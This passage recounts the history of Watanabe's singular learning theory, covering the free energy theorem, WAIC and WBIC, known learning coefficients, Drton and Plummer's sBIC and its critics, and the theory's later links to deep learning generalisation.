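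Watanabe announced the free energy theorem in a 1999 conference paper, *Algebraic analysis for neural network learning*, which gave the expansion and obtained λ and m from the Bernstein-Sato polynomial. The algorithm based on resolution of singularities dates from the same year. The first NIPS paper, printed in 2000, presented the expansion, the algorithm and the bounds on λ and m together, and the second covered priors and true distributions outside the model. *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (Watanabe, 2001) followed in *Neural Computation*. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) credits the learning coefficient to the 2001 article, but the 1999 papers already contain it under the name λ₁.

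The first NIPS paper states that multilayer networks and normal mixtures are "better learning machines than regular ones if Bayes estimation is applied". This claim goes further than the theorem. The average prediction error after n observations equals the increase in the average free energy from n to n + 1, which suggests an error of about λ/n. But the theorem determines the free energy only up to a bounded term, and changes in that term from one n to the next could be larger than λ/n. Watanabe therefore stated the result for prediction on the assumption that the error has an expansion of the usual kind. Neither NIPS paper reports simulations.

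In his report on his research grant for fiscal year 2000, written in Japanese, Watanabe described the approach as one he had originated himself, not imported from research abroad. He listed the tasks for the following year: to calculate the prediction accuracy of specific models, to run simulations to test whether the theory was useful in practice, and to derive the asymptotic form of the prediction error rigorously.

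## Prediction error, WAIC and WBIC, 2001 to 2013

The free energy measures how well a model accounts for a whole data set, but many users care more about how well the model will predict the next observation. During the 2000s Watanabe extended the theory to prediction. He then found two formulas, WAIC, which estimates the prediction error, and WBIC, which estimates the free energy. Both work from the data alone, without knowing λ.

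### Generalisation error and training error

A Bayesian predicts a new observation x with p*(x), the average of p(x|w) over the posterior. The generalisation error is the average of log(p₀(x)/p*(x)) over new data, where p₀ is the best distribution in the model. The training error is the average of the same quantity over the n observations used to compute the posterior. It is usually negative, because p* is fitted to those observations.

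Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, proved the error of λ/n that the free energy theorem only suggests, by showing that n times the error converges, both in distribution and on average. For large n, the averages over data sets are

generalisation error ≈ λ/n, training error ≈ (λ − 2ν)/n.

The second number, ν, is called the singular fluctuation. For each training observation Xᵢ, the log density log p(Xᵢ|w) has a variance as w varies over the posterior. The sum of these variances over all n observations is the functional variance V, and ν is half the limit of V's expected value as n grows. It measures how much the parameters that the posterior still allows differ in the densities they assign to the training data.

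In a regular model that contains the truth, λ = ν = d/2. The errors are then d/(2n) and −d/(2n), and the gap between them is d/n, which is AIC's correction per observation. The value of ν is easy to check for a normal distribution with unknown mean w and variance 1. With a flat prior, the posterior is normal with variance 1/n, centered on the sample mean x̄, so the posterior variance of log p(Xᵢ|w) is close to (Xᵢ − x̄)²/n. Summed over the n observations, these variances come to about 1, which gives ν = 1/2 for one parameter.

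If a regular model does not contain the true distribution, λ is still d/2 but 2ν becomes the trace of IJ⁻¹, where I is the Fisher matrix and J is the matrix of second derivatives of the population loss. Murata and colleagues use this trace as the complexity measure in their criterion. *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) covers regular models that do not contain the true distribution. In singular models λ and ν generally differ, and ν is much harder to calculate, because no pole of the zeta function is known to give it.

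The same two numbers determine the errors of a cruder predictor, which uses a single parameter drawn at random from the posterior. Its average generalisation error is (λ + ν)/n and its training error is (λ − ν)/n. Averaging over the posterior therefore lowers both errors by ν/n.

All these formulas hold for a fixed truth and a growing sample. In 2002, Watanabe and Amari's *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine* examined truths that lie close to the singular set but not on it. Their model multiplies a weighted sum of N uncorrelated functions by one more weight, a. It can represent the same functions as an ordinary regression with N coefficients, whose error is N/(2n). When the true function is zero, the error of their model is 1/(2n), whatever N is.

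They then let the true function shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so that collecting more data never makes clear whether it is zero. As its size grows relative to 1/√n, the error rises towards N/(2n). For N of 4 or more, the error always stays below that value. With noise of variance 1, it exceeds that value for N = 2 once the size of the true function is above 2.8/√n, and for N = 3 when the size is between 3.8/√n and 6.8/√n. The benefit of a singular model therefore extends to true functions near the singular set, though in low dimensions it can become a small loss.

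### Maximum likelihood against averaging

For large samples from a regular model, maximum likelihood predicts as well as Bayesian averaging, but in a singular model it can do much worse. Suppose the model is y = a·eⱼ(x) + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and j selects one of 1,000 uncorrelated functions of average square 1. Suppose also that the true function is zero. For each j, the best-fitting weight a is about Zⱼ/√n, where Zⱼ is a standard normal variable. Maximum likelihood picks the j with the largest Zⱼ². Its average error is half the average of that largest Zⱼ², divided by n, which is about 6/n.

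The posterior weights each function in proportion to exp(Zⱼ²/2). Because the functions are uncorrelated, a weighted average of many fits is much smaller than the largest fit. The average error is 0.5/n because λ = 1/2, and adding more functions does not change this limit.

In the one-neuron model, the input weight b corresponds to j. More generally, the error of maximum likelihood depends on the maximum of a Gaussian process over the set of true parameters, the same kind of maximum that Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat found in the likelihood ratio. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, concludes that maximum likelihood is not appropriate for singular models. His comparison concerns the exact maximum of the likelihood, which a network trained by gradient descent may never reach.

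### WAIC

The generalisation error exceeds the training error by 2ν/n on average, and the functional variance V has an average close to 2ν. Adding V/n to the training loss therefore corrects it. The widely applicable information criterion is

WAIC = −(1/n) Σ log p*(Xᵢ) + V/n.

To compute both terms, a user draws a few thousand parameters from the posterior, records log p(Xᵢ|w) for every observation and draw, and computes an average and a variance for each observation. The calculation does not use λ, ν or the true distribution. In 2007 Watanabe wrote the correction as twice the difference between the training losses of the two predictors described above, which also averages 2ν/n for large n.

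Leave-one-out cross-validation shows why a variance is the right correction. It predicts each Xᵢ from a posterior computed without Xᵢ. Removing an observation from the posterior means dividing by its likelihood, so the prediction for Xᵢ becomes 1/E[1/p(Xᵢ|w)], where E is the average over the full posterior. Write ℓ for log p(Xᵢ|w), with posterior mean μ and variance v. The two losses at Xᵢ are

left out: log E[exp(−ℓ)] ≈ −μ + v/2,

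included: −log E[exp(ℓ)] ≈ −μ − v/2.

They differ by v, and averaging v over the observations gives V/n. The next terms in the two expansions are equal, so WAIC and cross-validation differ only by an amount of order 1/n². This calculation requires only that the fluctuations of ℓ shrink as n grows, which Watanabe proved by resolution of singularities, so it holds even when the posterior is not Gaussian.

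Watanabe tested the result on a network with three inputs, three outputs and three tanh neurons, where the true function needed only one neuron. The network has 18 parameters, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = ν = 9. He estimated λ at about 5.6 and ν at about 7.9. Over 100 data sets of 200 observations, the average training error was −0.051. Adding V/n, about 0.079, gives an estimated generalisation error of 0.028, and the measured error was 0.026. AIC's correction of 18/200 would have given 0.039.

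The same experiment included the deviance information criterion (DIC), an earlier Bayesian criterion that evaluates the model at the posterior mean of its parameters. In a singular model, that mean can lie far from every good parameter. For a single neuron, (a, b) and (−a, −b) are equally good, but their average, (0, 0), gives a neuron that always outputs zero. DIC's average estimate of the error was −35.1.

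WAIC is accurate on average over data sets, but it can be misleading for a single data set. Watanabe proved that the generalisation error and the cross-validation error add up to 2λ/n, with a random remainder that becomes negligible. If a sample gives a low WAIC, the true error for that sample is therefore likely to be high. In the experiment, the correlation between the two was −0.87. Choosing the model with the lowest WAIC improves prediction on average but does not guarantee the best model for a particular sample.

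### WBIC

WBIC estimates the free energy. Computing it directly requires integrating over the whole parameter space, and approximating it by λ log n requires knowing λ. Watanabe avoids both in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (preprint 2012, journal article 2013) by using a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power β between 0 and 1, called the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the tempered posterior is the prior, and at β = 1 it is the ordinary posterior.

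With Lₙ and φ as before, define

F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−βnLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

Then F(0) = 0 and F(1) is the free energy. The derivative of F at β is the average of nLₙ(w) under the tempered posterior, so the free energy is the mean of these averages as β runs from 0 to 1. The averages fall steadily as β rises, so the average equals the free energy at exactly one value of β. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) calls finding this value a challenging task. Watanabe showed that for large n it is close to 1/log n, whatever the model.

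The volume argument behind the free energy theorem explains this value. The prior density of parameters with excess loss t is proportional to t^(λ−1) near zero, apart from logarithmic factors. Tempering multiplies it by about exp(−nβt), and the result has mean λ/(nβ). The average of nLₙ under the tempered posterior is therefore about nLₙ(w₀) + λ/β. This equals nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n when 1/β = log n. The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion is

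WBIC = the average of nLₙ(w) under the posterior tempered at β = 1/log n.

At n = 1,000, β is about 0.145. One sampler run at this temperature replaces the many runs at different temperatures needed to integrate accurately over β. In a regular model, the difference between WBIC and BIC vanishes as n grows.

In the one-neuron example with K = a²b² on the unit square, ignoring noise in the data, WBIC's penalty is 2.46 at n = 1,000, compared with the exact value of 2.08, and 5.86 at n = 1,000,000, compared with 4.96. The gap widens because WBIC has no counterpart to the log log n term, which is present here because m = 2. Noise can add a larger error. According to *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019), WBIC can differ from the free energy of a single data set by order √(log n), although the average error over data sets is only of order log log n.

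Watanabe tested WBIC on reduced-rank regression, a linear network that multiplies the input by a matrix A and then by a matrix B. With six inputs, six outputs and H hidden units, the product BA has rank at most H. He set the true rank to 3, drew 100 data sets of 500 observations and compared the models with H from 1 to 6. WBIC was lowest at H = 3 every time. The test was easy, since WBIC was about 3,000 higher at H = 2, and BIC would very probably have selected the same model. BIC's penalty rises by 37 for each additional hidden unit, while WBIC rose by only 6.8 from H = 3 to H = 4, so BIC would exclude some weak fourth components that WBIC would include.

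Averages of nLₙ at two temperatures also give an estimate of λ. Subtracting one average from the other cancels the unknown nLₙ(w₀), and dividing the result by the difference between the corresponding values of 1/β gives the estimate. The estimator of the local learning coefficient that researchers now use on trained networks descends from this method. In the same experiment, the two-temperature method gave the following averages.

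| Hidden units H | Half the parameter count | Exact λ | Average estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 |
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 |
| 6 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 |

The estimates fall slightly short for the larger models, and their standard deviations over the 100 data sets range from 0.47 to 0.88.

WAIC and WBIC can favour different models even when both are accurate, because the model that predicts best need not have the lowest free energy. In an example from Watanabe and Amari, the true function shrinks like 1/√n, and minimising the free energy selects the zero function with a probability that tends to one, however large the constant in front of 1/√n. Yet the larger model predicts better when that constant is large.

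Watanabe collected the theory in two books. *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) contains the full proofs, and the WAIC and WBIC papers rely on it for their main lemmas. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018) is organised around Bayesian statistics instead of geometry. It treats regular posteriors before general ones and has chapters on Monte Carlo sampling and information criteria.

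### Known values of the learning coefficient

The exact values in the table come from Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe, who in 2005 determined λ for every case of reduced-rank regression. When A and B are both k × k matrices and the true product is zero, λ is 3k²/8 for even k, while half the parameter count is k². An ordinary regression that estimated the k² entries of the product directly would have λ = k²/2, so writing the matrix as a product lowers λ without changing which functions the model can represent.

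In 2024 Aoyagi extended the calculation to linear networks of any depth. When the true function is zero and every layer has width 12, her formula gives λ = 72 with one matrix, 54 with two, 48 with three and 45 with four. Half the parameter count rises from 72 to 288 over the same range.

Keisuke Yamazaki and Watanabe published upper bounds for mixtures in 2003. The simplest case, which can be worked out by hand, is a mixture of two bell curves with variance 1 and unknown means, when the truth is a single such curve. If c is the mean of the first curve, b the distance from it to the mean of the second and a the weight of the second, then near a = 0 the divergence behaves like (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, a polynomial that Watanabe also uses as an example. Substituting u = ab + c turns this into u² + a²b⁴. The first term contributes 1/2 to λ and the second 1/4, so λ = 3/4, half the regular value of 3/2.

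In 2005, Dmitry Rusakov and Dan Geiger studied naive Bayes networks, in which a hidden class influences several observed features that are independent of one another within each class. A network with two classes and k yes-or-no features has 2k + 1 parameters. If the features are in fact unrelated and k is at least 3, λ is (k + 1)/2. For ten features, λ is 5.5, whereas BIC would use 10.5.

Results for nonlinear networks mostly concern a single hidden layer. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives a bound for a wide class of smooth activation functions and explains it as a shopping problem. One example is a network of H tanh neurons with one input and one output, where the true function is zero. The Taylor series of tanh has terms of order 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the network's output is zero only if the neurons' contributions cancel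 at each order. Each cancellation is a condition with a price equal to its order. The budget is H, and 2λ is at most the number of conditions it can buy, counting fractions.

One neuron covers the first condition, so λ is at most 1/2. Two neurons cover the first condition and a third of the second, so the bound is 2/3. Both match the values Watanabe found by resolution. A hundred neurons cover the orders 1, 3, …, 19, which add up to 100, so the bound is 5, although half the parameter count is 100. With one input, the bound agrees with exact values that Aoyagi had obtained earlier. With more inputs it can be too high. For reduced-rank regression with square matrices, it gives k²/2, where the exact value is 3k²/8. Kurumadani also credits Aoyagi with the learning coefficient for ReLU activations, in work from 2025.

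Polynomial networks, whose activation function is a power xʳ, are easier to analyse because their outputs are polynomials in the weights. In *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, Graziani (2026) defines d as the number of parameters minus the number of directions that only rescale neurons. He proves that λ = d/2 if, at every real parameter that represents the truth, the output changes to first order along all d remaining directions. If the output does not change to first order along one of them at some such parameter inside the allowed region, and the truth does not belong to a smaller architecture, λ is below d/2.

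He shows that some singular points in the set of functions a network can represent leave λ unchanged. These points arise where separate sheets of the set cross, and each sheet is smooth at its own parameters. Instead, degeneracy in the map from weights to functions lowers λ. For example, the functions represented by a single-neuron network, b(ax)ʳ, form a straight line, which has no singular points, yet λ falls from 1/2 to 1/(2r) when the true function is zero.

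Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give what they believe is the first algorithm that always finds the exact local learning coefficient for a polynomial in two variables. They applied it to deep polynomial networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer, and found that λ can decrease as layers are added, as it can in Aoyagi's linear networks.

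There is still no general formula for λ in networks with several hidden layers and activations such as tanh. Kurumadani leaves extending his bound beyond one hidden layer to future work. Less is known when a singular model does not contain the true distribution, which is normal for a network trained on real data. Watanabe wrote in 2010 that λ and ν were both unknown in that case. The theory also assumes independent observations, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues list extending it to dependent data as an open problem.

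## Why the theory stayed at the margin of statistics and machine learning until about 2020

Applied statisticians started using WAIC within a few years of its publication, but until about 2020 few people outside Japan worked on the theory behind it.

### A small literature

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who later helped bring the theory to deep learning, told the podcast host Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that he had found "a very small community" of Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan. The one exception he named was Shaowei Lin, who had written his doctoral thesis on the subject in the United States with the mathematician Bernd Sturmfels.

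Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, cite eleven papers as examples of work on λ for particular models, eight of which Watanabe or Miki Aoyagi wrote or co-wrote. They report that statisticians still routinely used the ordinary BIC to choose the number of groups in a mixture or the number of factors in factor analysis, although both problems involve singular models. To their knowledge, no earlier statistical method had used known values of λ, although the free energy theorem was by then more than ten years old.

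Outside Japan, the theory drew the most interest in algebraic statistics, which treats statistical models as sets defined by polynomial equations. Watanabe spoke at a seminar on the subject in Berkeley in December 2008. *Lectures on Algebraic Statistics* by Drton, Sturmfels and Seth Sullivant (2009) introduces his theorem, and Lin developed algebraic methods for computing λ. Drton and Plummer began collaborating at an American Institute of Mathematics workshop.

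### How WAIC and WBIC spread

WAIC reached far more people than the theorems did. Andrew Gelman, Jessica Hwang and Aki Vehtari compared it with AIC and DIC in *Understanding Predictive Information Criteria for Bayesian Models* (2014), noting that WAIC averages over the posterior, whereas the other two rely on a point estimate. Two widely used textbooks, the third edition of *Bayesian Data Analysis* and Richard McElreath's *Statistical Rethinking*, teach the criterion. Vehtari, Gelman and Jonah Gabry then put it into loo, an R package that works with the Bayesian modelling program Stan.

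The same three authors came to prefer a form of leave-one-out cross-validation. Their method leaves out Xᵢ by weighting each posterior sample by 1/p(Xᵢ|w). A few samples that fit Xᵢ badly can receive very large weights and dominate the result. Vehtari and his co-authors therefore fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights and replace those weights with values from the fitted curve. If the fitted distribution's shape parameter exceeds about 0.7, the estimate for that observation is unreliable.

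In their 2017 paper on the method, they found it more robust than WAIC when the prior is weak or when single observations have a strong influence. WAIC's variance correction is accurate only if the log density of each observation varies little over the posterior. Watanabe advises computing both, since a large difference means at least one is wrong.

Computing WAIC with the loo package requires no algebraic geometry, only a table of log densities. Most users fit hierarchical regressions and similar models for reasons unrelated to Watanabe's work. The adoption of WAIC is therefore weak evidence that statisticians were interested in singular learning theory.

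Evidence on WBIC is harder to weigh. Murfet told Filan that statisticians use it very widely in place of BIC, but he gave no figures. Specialists who tested it reported mixed results. Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2016), in *Discussion of "A Bayesian information criterion for singular models"*, compared WBIC with a more exact but more computationally demanding estimate of the marginal likelihood for Gaussian mixtures, using 100 data sets of 50 observations and 100 of 1,000. WBIC tended to overestimate the marginal likelihood, most clearly in the small samples. The error was in the opposite direction in the one-neuron example, where WBIC's penalty was too large. Friel and colleagues also noted that WBIC's performance can depend heavily on the prior, as with any Bayesian method of model choice.

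### sBIC and the circularity it resolves

Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer asked how a statistician could put λ itself into a criterion. Replacing the d/2 in BIC by λ is difficult because λ depends on the true distribution. For example, a linear regression with three inputs and five outputs, whose coefficient matrix has rank at most 3, has a learning coefficient of 9/2, 11/2, 13/2 or 15/2 when the true matrix has rank 0, 1, 2 or 3, respectively. To choose the right value, the statistician would need to know the rank that the model comparison is meant to find.

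Estimating the true matrix first does not help. Noise adds small components in every direction, so the best-fitting matrix of rank at most 3 almost always has rank exactly 3, even if the true matrix has rank 1. The estimated λ is then 15/2, and the criterion reduces to BIC. Averaging λ over the posterior of the rank-3 model also gives 15/2, because matrices of lower rank have posterior probability zero.

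Drton and Plummer average over the smaller models instead. Number the models so that each contains the ones before it, and let λᵢⱼ and mᵢⱼ be the learning coefficient and multiplicity of model i when the truth is a typical member of model j. For each pair with j ≤ i, define

Lᵢⱼ = (maximum likelihood of model i) · (log n)^(mᵢⱼ − 1) / n^(λᵢⱼ).

This approximates the marginal likelihood of model i on the assumption that the truth lies in model j. The natural next step is to average Lᵢⱼ over j, weighting each term by the posterior probability of model j. But these probabilities are proportional to the marginal likelihoods, which are the quantities the method is supposed to approximate. Drton and Plummer get round this second circularity by writing the unknown approximation Lᵢ on both sides of the equation. With equal prior probabilities for the models,

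Lᵢ = (Lᵢ₁L₁ + … + LᵢᵢLᵢ) / (L₁ + … + Lᵢ).

They describe this step as heuristic, not as a derivation. The smallest model has only one term, so L₁ = L₁₁, which is the exponential of its BIC. Once the earlier values are known, the equation for Lᵢ is quadratic:

Lᵢ² + b·Lᵢ − c = 0,

where b is the sum of Lⱼ over j < i, minus Lᵢᵢ, and c is the sum of LᵢⱼLⱼ over j < i. Since c is positive, there is exactly one positive solution, and its logarithm is the singular Bayesian information criterion, sBIC. In a regular model every λᵢⱼ is d/2, so sBIC equals BIC.

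The penalty for a mixture of two bell curves with variance 1 depends on how many groups there really are, with λ = 3/4 for one and 3/2 for two. Drton and Plummer checked these values by computing the marginal likelihood directly, with ten million draws from the prior for each data set and 200 data sets at each sample size from 50 to 100. They plotted twice the logarithm of its ratio to the likelihood of the true distribution against log n, which in theory gives a slope of −2λ. The slope was −2.98 with two groups, against a prediction of −3, and −1.62 with one, against −1.5.

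The one-group model has λ = 1/2, so at n = 1,000 its penalty is 3.45. The table gives the two-group model's penalty and the resulting odds in favour of two groups, for three possible gains in maximum log-likelihood from adding the second group.

| Gain in log-likelihood | BIC penalty | sBIC penalty | Odds by BIC | Odds by sBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 5.5 | 1 to 368 | 1 to 2.8 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 1 to 6.7 | 4.7 to 1 |
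| 20 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 485,000 to 1 | 485,000 to 1 |

When the second group hardly improves the fit, most of the weight goes to the one-group model and the penalty stays close to (3/4) log n, or 5.2. The penalty rises to the BIC value when the data clearly show a second group. The two criteria disagree when the data are ambiguous.

Drton and Plummer prove two results about large samples. The probability that sBIC is highest for the smallest true model tends to one, and for every true model sBIC differs from the log marginal likelihood only by a bounded amount. BIC has the first property in many singular problems but generally lacks the second. In the proof, a false model's likelihood shrinks exponentially relative to a true model's, and the smallest true model has the lowest penalty, so nearly all the weight goes to the value of λ for the true distribution. The proof assumes, among other things,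 that the likelihood ratio between any two true models stays bounded, which fails for Hartigan's mixture unless the user restricts the means.

In simulations, sBIC improved on BIC most at moderate sample sizes. For a regression with 15 inputs, 10 outputs and true rank 5, sBIC selected the correct rank in the great majority of 200 data sets of 300 observations, while BIC selected rank 3 or 4 in virtually all of them. At 1,000 observations, each criterion failed only twice. WBIC gave more scattered results, but Drton and Plummer had used the default prior from Watanabe's published code and thought a better prior would improve them.

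They also reanalysed 143 observations of changes in six exchange rates. An earlier Bayesian study had put the probability of two underlying factors at 0.88 under one prior and 0.98 under another, with the remaining probability on three factors. Probabilities from sBIC were closer to these values than those from BIC, which were too high for two factors.

### What the discussants objected to

The journal version, Drton and Plummer (2017), appeared in Series B of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* after a reading before the Society in October 2016. This was a prominent venue for a theory with so small a following, and the discussants included well-known Bayesian statisticians.

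Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, welcomed Drton and Plummer's paper but doubted that sBIC would be widely useful. BIC is popular because non-specialists can apply it to almost anything with standard software. To use sBIC, one must first know λ and m for every pair of models, which restricts it to problems someone has already analysed. Drton and Plummer partly answer this by showing that upper bounds on λ, obtained by little more than counting parameters, also work well. The exact values for Gaussian mixtures with unknown variances, a very common model, were not known when they wrote.

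Robert and Rousseau also asked why anyone who accepts Bayesian averaging should apply it to an approximation instead of computing the marginal likelihood itself. The usual reply is that BIC doesn't require the user to choose a prior. They considered this reply weak, because the prior drops out only in the limit of large samples, and in singular models it can have a strong influence at finite sample sizes.

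Drton and Plummer's own experiments with latent class analysis show that users of sBIC still have to choose a prior. The task is to find how many hidden classes explain a set of yes-or-no items, and the prior on the class sizes has a parameter φ. In the version of sBIC they used, each unnecessary class adds (φ/2) log n to the penalty. With eight items and 50 observations, this is 2.0 for φ = 1 (a uniform prior) and 7.8 for φ = 4, while BIC adds 17.6. When the data came from four classes of equal size, BIC gave the right number in 3 of 100 samples and sBIC with φ = 4 in 85. With φ = 1, however, sBIC gave the largest number of classes allowed in all but a handful of cases across their experiments. Drton and Plummer recommend setting φ to about half the number of items.

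Another objection was that a model's score depends on which smaller models the user includes in the comparison. Robert and Rousseau called this strange but not crucial unless there are many models. Drton and Plummer would also have liked to avoid it, but that would require an approximation to the marginal likelihood that is accurate uniformly over all true distributions, including those close to a singularity, and they knew of no such result in statistics. Because of this dependence, the user must also fit every candidate model, which is impossible when there are too many to list.

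### Explanations for the neglect

According to Drton and Plummer, who write from direct experience, one obstacle was that earlier results on λ had a "negative flavor" for statisticians. The results showed how wrong BIC's penalty could be but offered no alternative. The obvious replacement, a penalty based on λ, was unusable until sBIC because λ depends on the unknown truth. This explanation is documented and fits the dates, but it applies only to methods that use λ. WAIC had avoided the problem by 2010, and WBIC by 2013.

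λ is also hard to calculate. Murfet told Filan that progress had often meant one PhD student using hard algebraic geometry to work out the coefficient of one model. As late as 2026, Kurumadani wrote that finding it generally requires an analysis specific to each model. A practitioner with a new model could therefore expect no help from the theory for years.

The older methods also worked well enough for many purposes. In many singular problems, BIC finds the right number of groups or factors if the sample is large, so a statician who wanted only that number had little reason to change. Robert and Rousseau point out that even a penalty growing like log log n is sufficient for this. For prediction, cross-validation can be used without a theory of the posterior's shape, and Watanabe proved that WAIC agrees with it in large samples. The usefulness of these methods is documented, but its role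 in keeping people away from singular learning theory is inferred. The inference is persuasive because Vehtari and his co-authors chose cross-validation over WAIC.

The mathematics itself is the explanation that comes most readily to mind, since few statisticians learn resolution of singularities. Direct evidence for it is thin. Murfet, who is an algebraic geometer, recalled that when he first opened Watanabe's 2009 book he could not believe that geometry would be useful for statistics, and put it away. But statisticians could study the same phenomena without the geometry. Rousseau had worked with an "effective dimension" in 2007 and 2008, defined as the limit of

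−log P(K ≤ 1/n) / log n,

where P(K ≤ 1/n) is the prior probability of parameters whose divergence from the truth is at most 1/n. By Watanabe's volume formula this limit is λ. In 2011 she and Kerrie Mengersen analysed mixtures with more groups than the data need, and showed that under a suitable prior the weights of the extra groups shrink to zero. A user can then fit one large mixture and count the groups that remain, without comparing models at all. The difficulty of the geometry may have kept readers away from Watanabe's proofs, but it did not stop statisticians from working on singular posteriors.

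For neural networks, the main technical barrier was sampling. Watanabe's published test of WAIC used a network with 18 parameters, while the network that made deep learning famous in 2012 had about 60 million. Murfet said he had been extremely pessimistic about estimating λ for large networks, because the estimate seemed to require accurate samples from a posterior that nobody could sample accurately. This proved too pessimistic, since researchers later obtained useful estimates with a rough sampler called SGLD. Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh had published SGLD in 2011, but for most of the 2010s nobody in this small field tried it on the problem.

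Changing fashions in machine learning may also have contributed to the neglect. Many researchers in the field turned from neural networks to support vector machines and other methods in the 2000s, just as Watanabe was publishing his main results on networks. This would explain the field's lack of interest until about 2012, but not during the next eight years, when neural networks were the most studied models in machine learning. It also does not explain the lack of interest among statisticians, who used mixtures, factor analysis and hidden Markov models throughout. The explanation remains a conjecture because no one has documented a causal link.

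A related conjecture concerns what learning theorists wanted to prove. The field grew up beside computer science, where the standard aim is a guarantee for the worst case. A typical theorem considers a finite set of F possible predictors, each with an error between 0 and 1, and states that with probability 1 − δ none of them has a true error more than ε above its training error, provided that

n ≥ (log F + log(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

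A network with 30 weights stored as 32-bit numbers has 2⁹⁶⁰ possible settings, so for ε = δ = 0.05 the theorem requires about 134,000 examples. The guarantee holds for any data distribution and any way of choosing the weights. Watanabe's theory, by contrast, gives an average error of λ/n for one true distribution and one procedure, Bayesian averaging, and only in the limit of large n. If λ is 7, as it may be for a 30-parameter network with a simple target, an average divergence of 0.05 requires 140 examples. The two numbers are not directly comparable because they refer to different kinds of error. A theorist who wanted a guarantee at finite n would not have found one in Watanabe's book.

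In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can fit completely random labels, so a bound that covers every function such a network can learn gives almost no information about the network. Theorists became more open to other approaches, and the revival of singular learning theory followed within a few years. This timing fits the conjecture but does not prove it. Some learning theorists had also worked since the late 1990s on PAC-Bayes bounds, which average over a posterior, so the field was never closed to Bayesian ideas.

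Language and place of publication are the weakest explanation for the neglect. Watanabe spent his career in Japan and published his first paper on the subject in Japanese, but the central results appeared in English, at NIPS and in *Neural Computation*, within about two years. The WAIC and WBIC papers were both in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which is free to read, and Cambridge University Press published the 2009 book. It is more plausible that the theory spread slowly because most of the people Watanabe trained stayed in Japan, since new theories often spread through students who take posts elsewhere. Nobody appears to have tested this.

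### Whether the theory was dormant

Researchers continued to work on the theory between 2000 and 2020. Papers on λ for mixtures, naive Bayes networks, reduced-rank regression and graphical models appeared through the 2000s and 2010s, and Murfet spoke of dozens of papers on latent Dirichlet allocation, a model of topics in text. Aoyagi also published results on neural networks with one hidden layer in 2009 and, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2010, on restricted Boltzmann machines, an early building block of deep learning. *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Theory* (Watanabe, 2021) includes a short history of the theory's applications to practical problems.

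The phase transitions of the posterior as data accumulate were more clearly neglected than the rest of the theory. Murfet told Filan that, as far as he knew, only Watanabe and his collaborators had really studied them, and that until recently there had been few convincing examples in practice.

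## Mathematicians bring the theory to deep learning, 2016 to 2022

By the mid-2010s neural networks had millions of parameters, and learning theorists could not explain why such large networks predict well on new data. This puzzle gave mathematicians a reason to look again at Watanabe's theory.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave random labels to the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, still learned the label of every training picture. It classified 9.8% of new pictures correctly, no better than guessing. When they trained the same network on the real labels, it again learned every training label, but it also classified 85.8% of new pictures correctly.

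Zhang and colleagues trained the networks on random labels without adjusting any settings, and training took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted pictures made of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

Classical guarantees limit the gap between training error and true error by measuring the model's capacity. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well, on average, the best function in the model can match random labels of +1 and −1. For a network that fits random labels, it is close to its maximum of 1, and the resulting bound permits any error. Bounds based on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a model can label in every possible way, fail for the same reason. Uniform stability, which limits how much the learned predictor can change when one training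 example changes, does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish a network that has learned from one that has memorised.

Regularisation did not explain the difference either. Penalising large weights and randomly cropping the training pictures raised test accuracy only from 85.8% to 89.1%. Ten years later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from the observation that deep learning generalises well without a simple model class.

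### Flat minima and the Hessian

A popular answer at the time was that gradient descent finds flat minima, where the loss stays low over a wide region around the trained weights. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed in 1997 that such minima generalise better, since weights that need little precision take little information to describe. Researchers usually measured flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Large eigenvalues mean the loss curves sharply in some directions.

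In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed that the Hessian of the loss can change while the network's function stays the same. Suppose a ReLU neuron computes a·ReLU(bx) with b positive, and the true function is ReLU(x). Only the product ab matters, and with suitably scaled inputs the excess loss is ½(ab − 1)². At any point where ab = 1, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are 0 and a² + b². The larger one is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), though both points give the same predictions. Dinh and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, starting from any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, multiplying one layer's weights and dividing the other's by the same positive number can make the largest eigenvalue as large as one likes.

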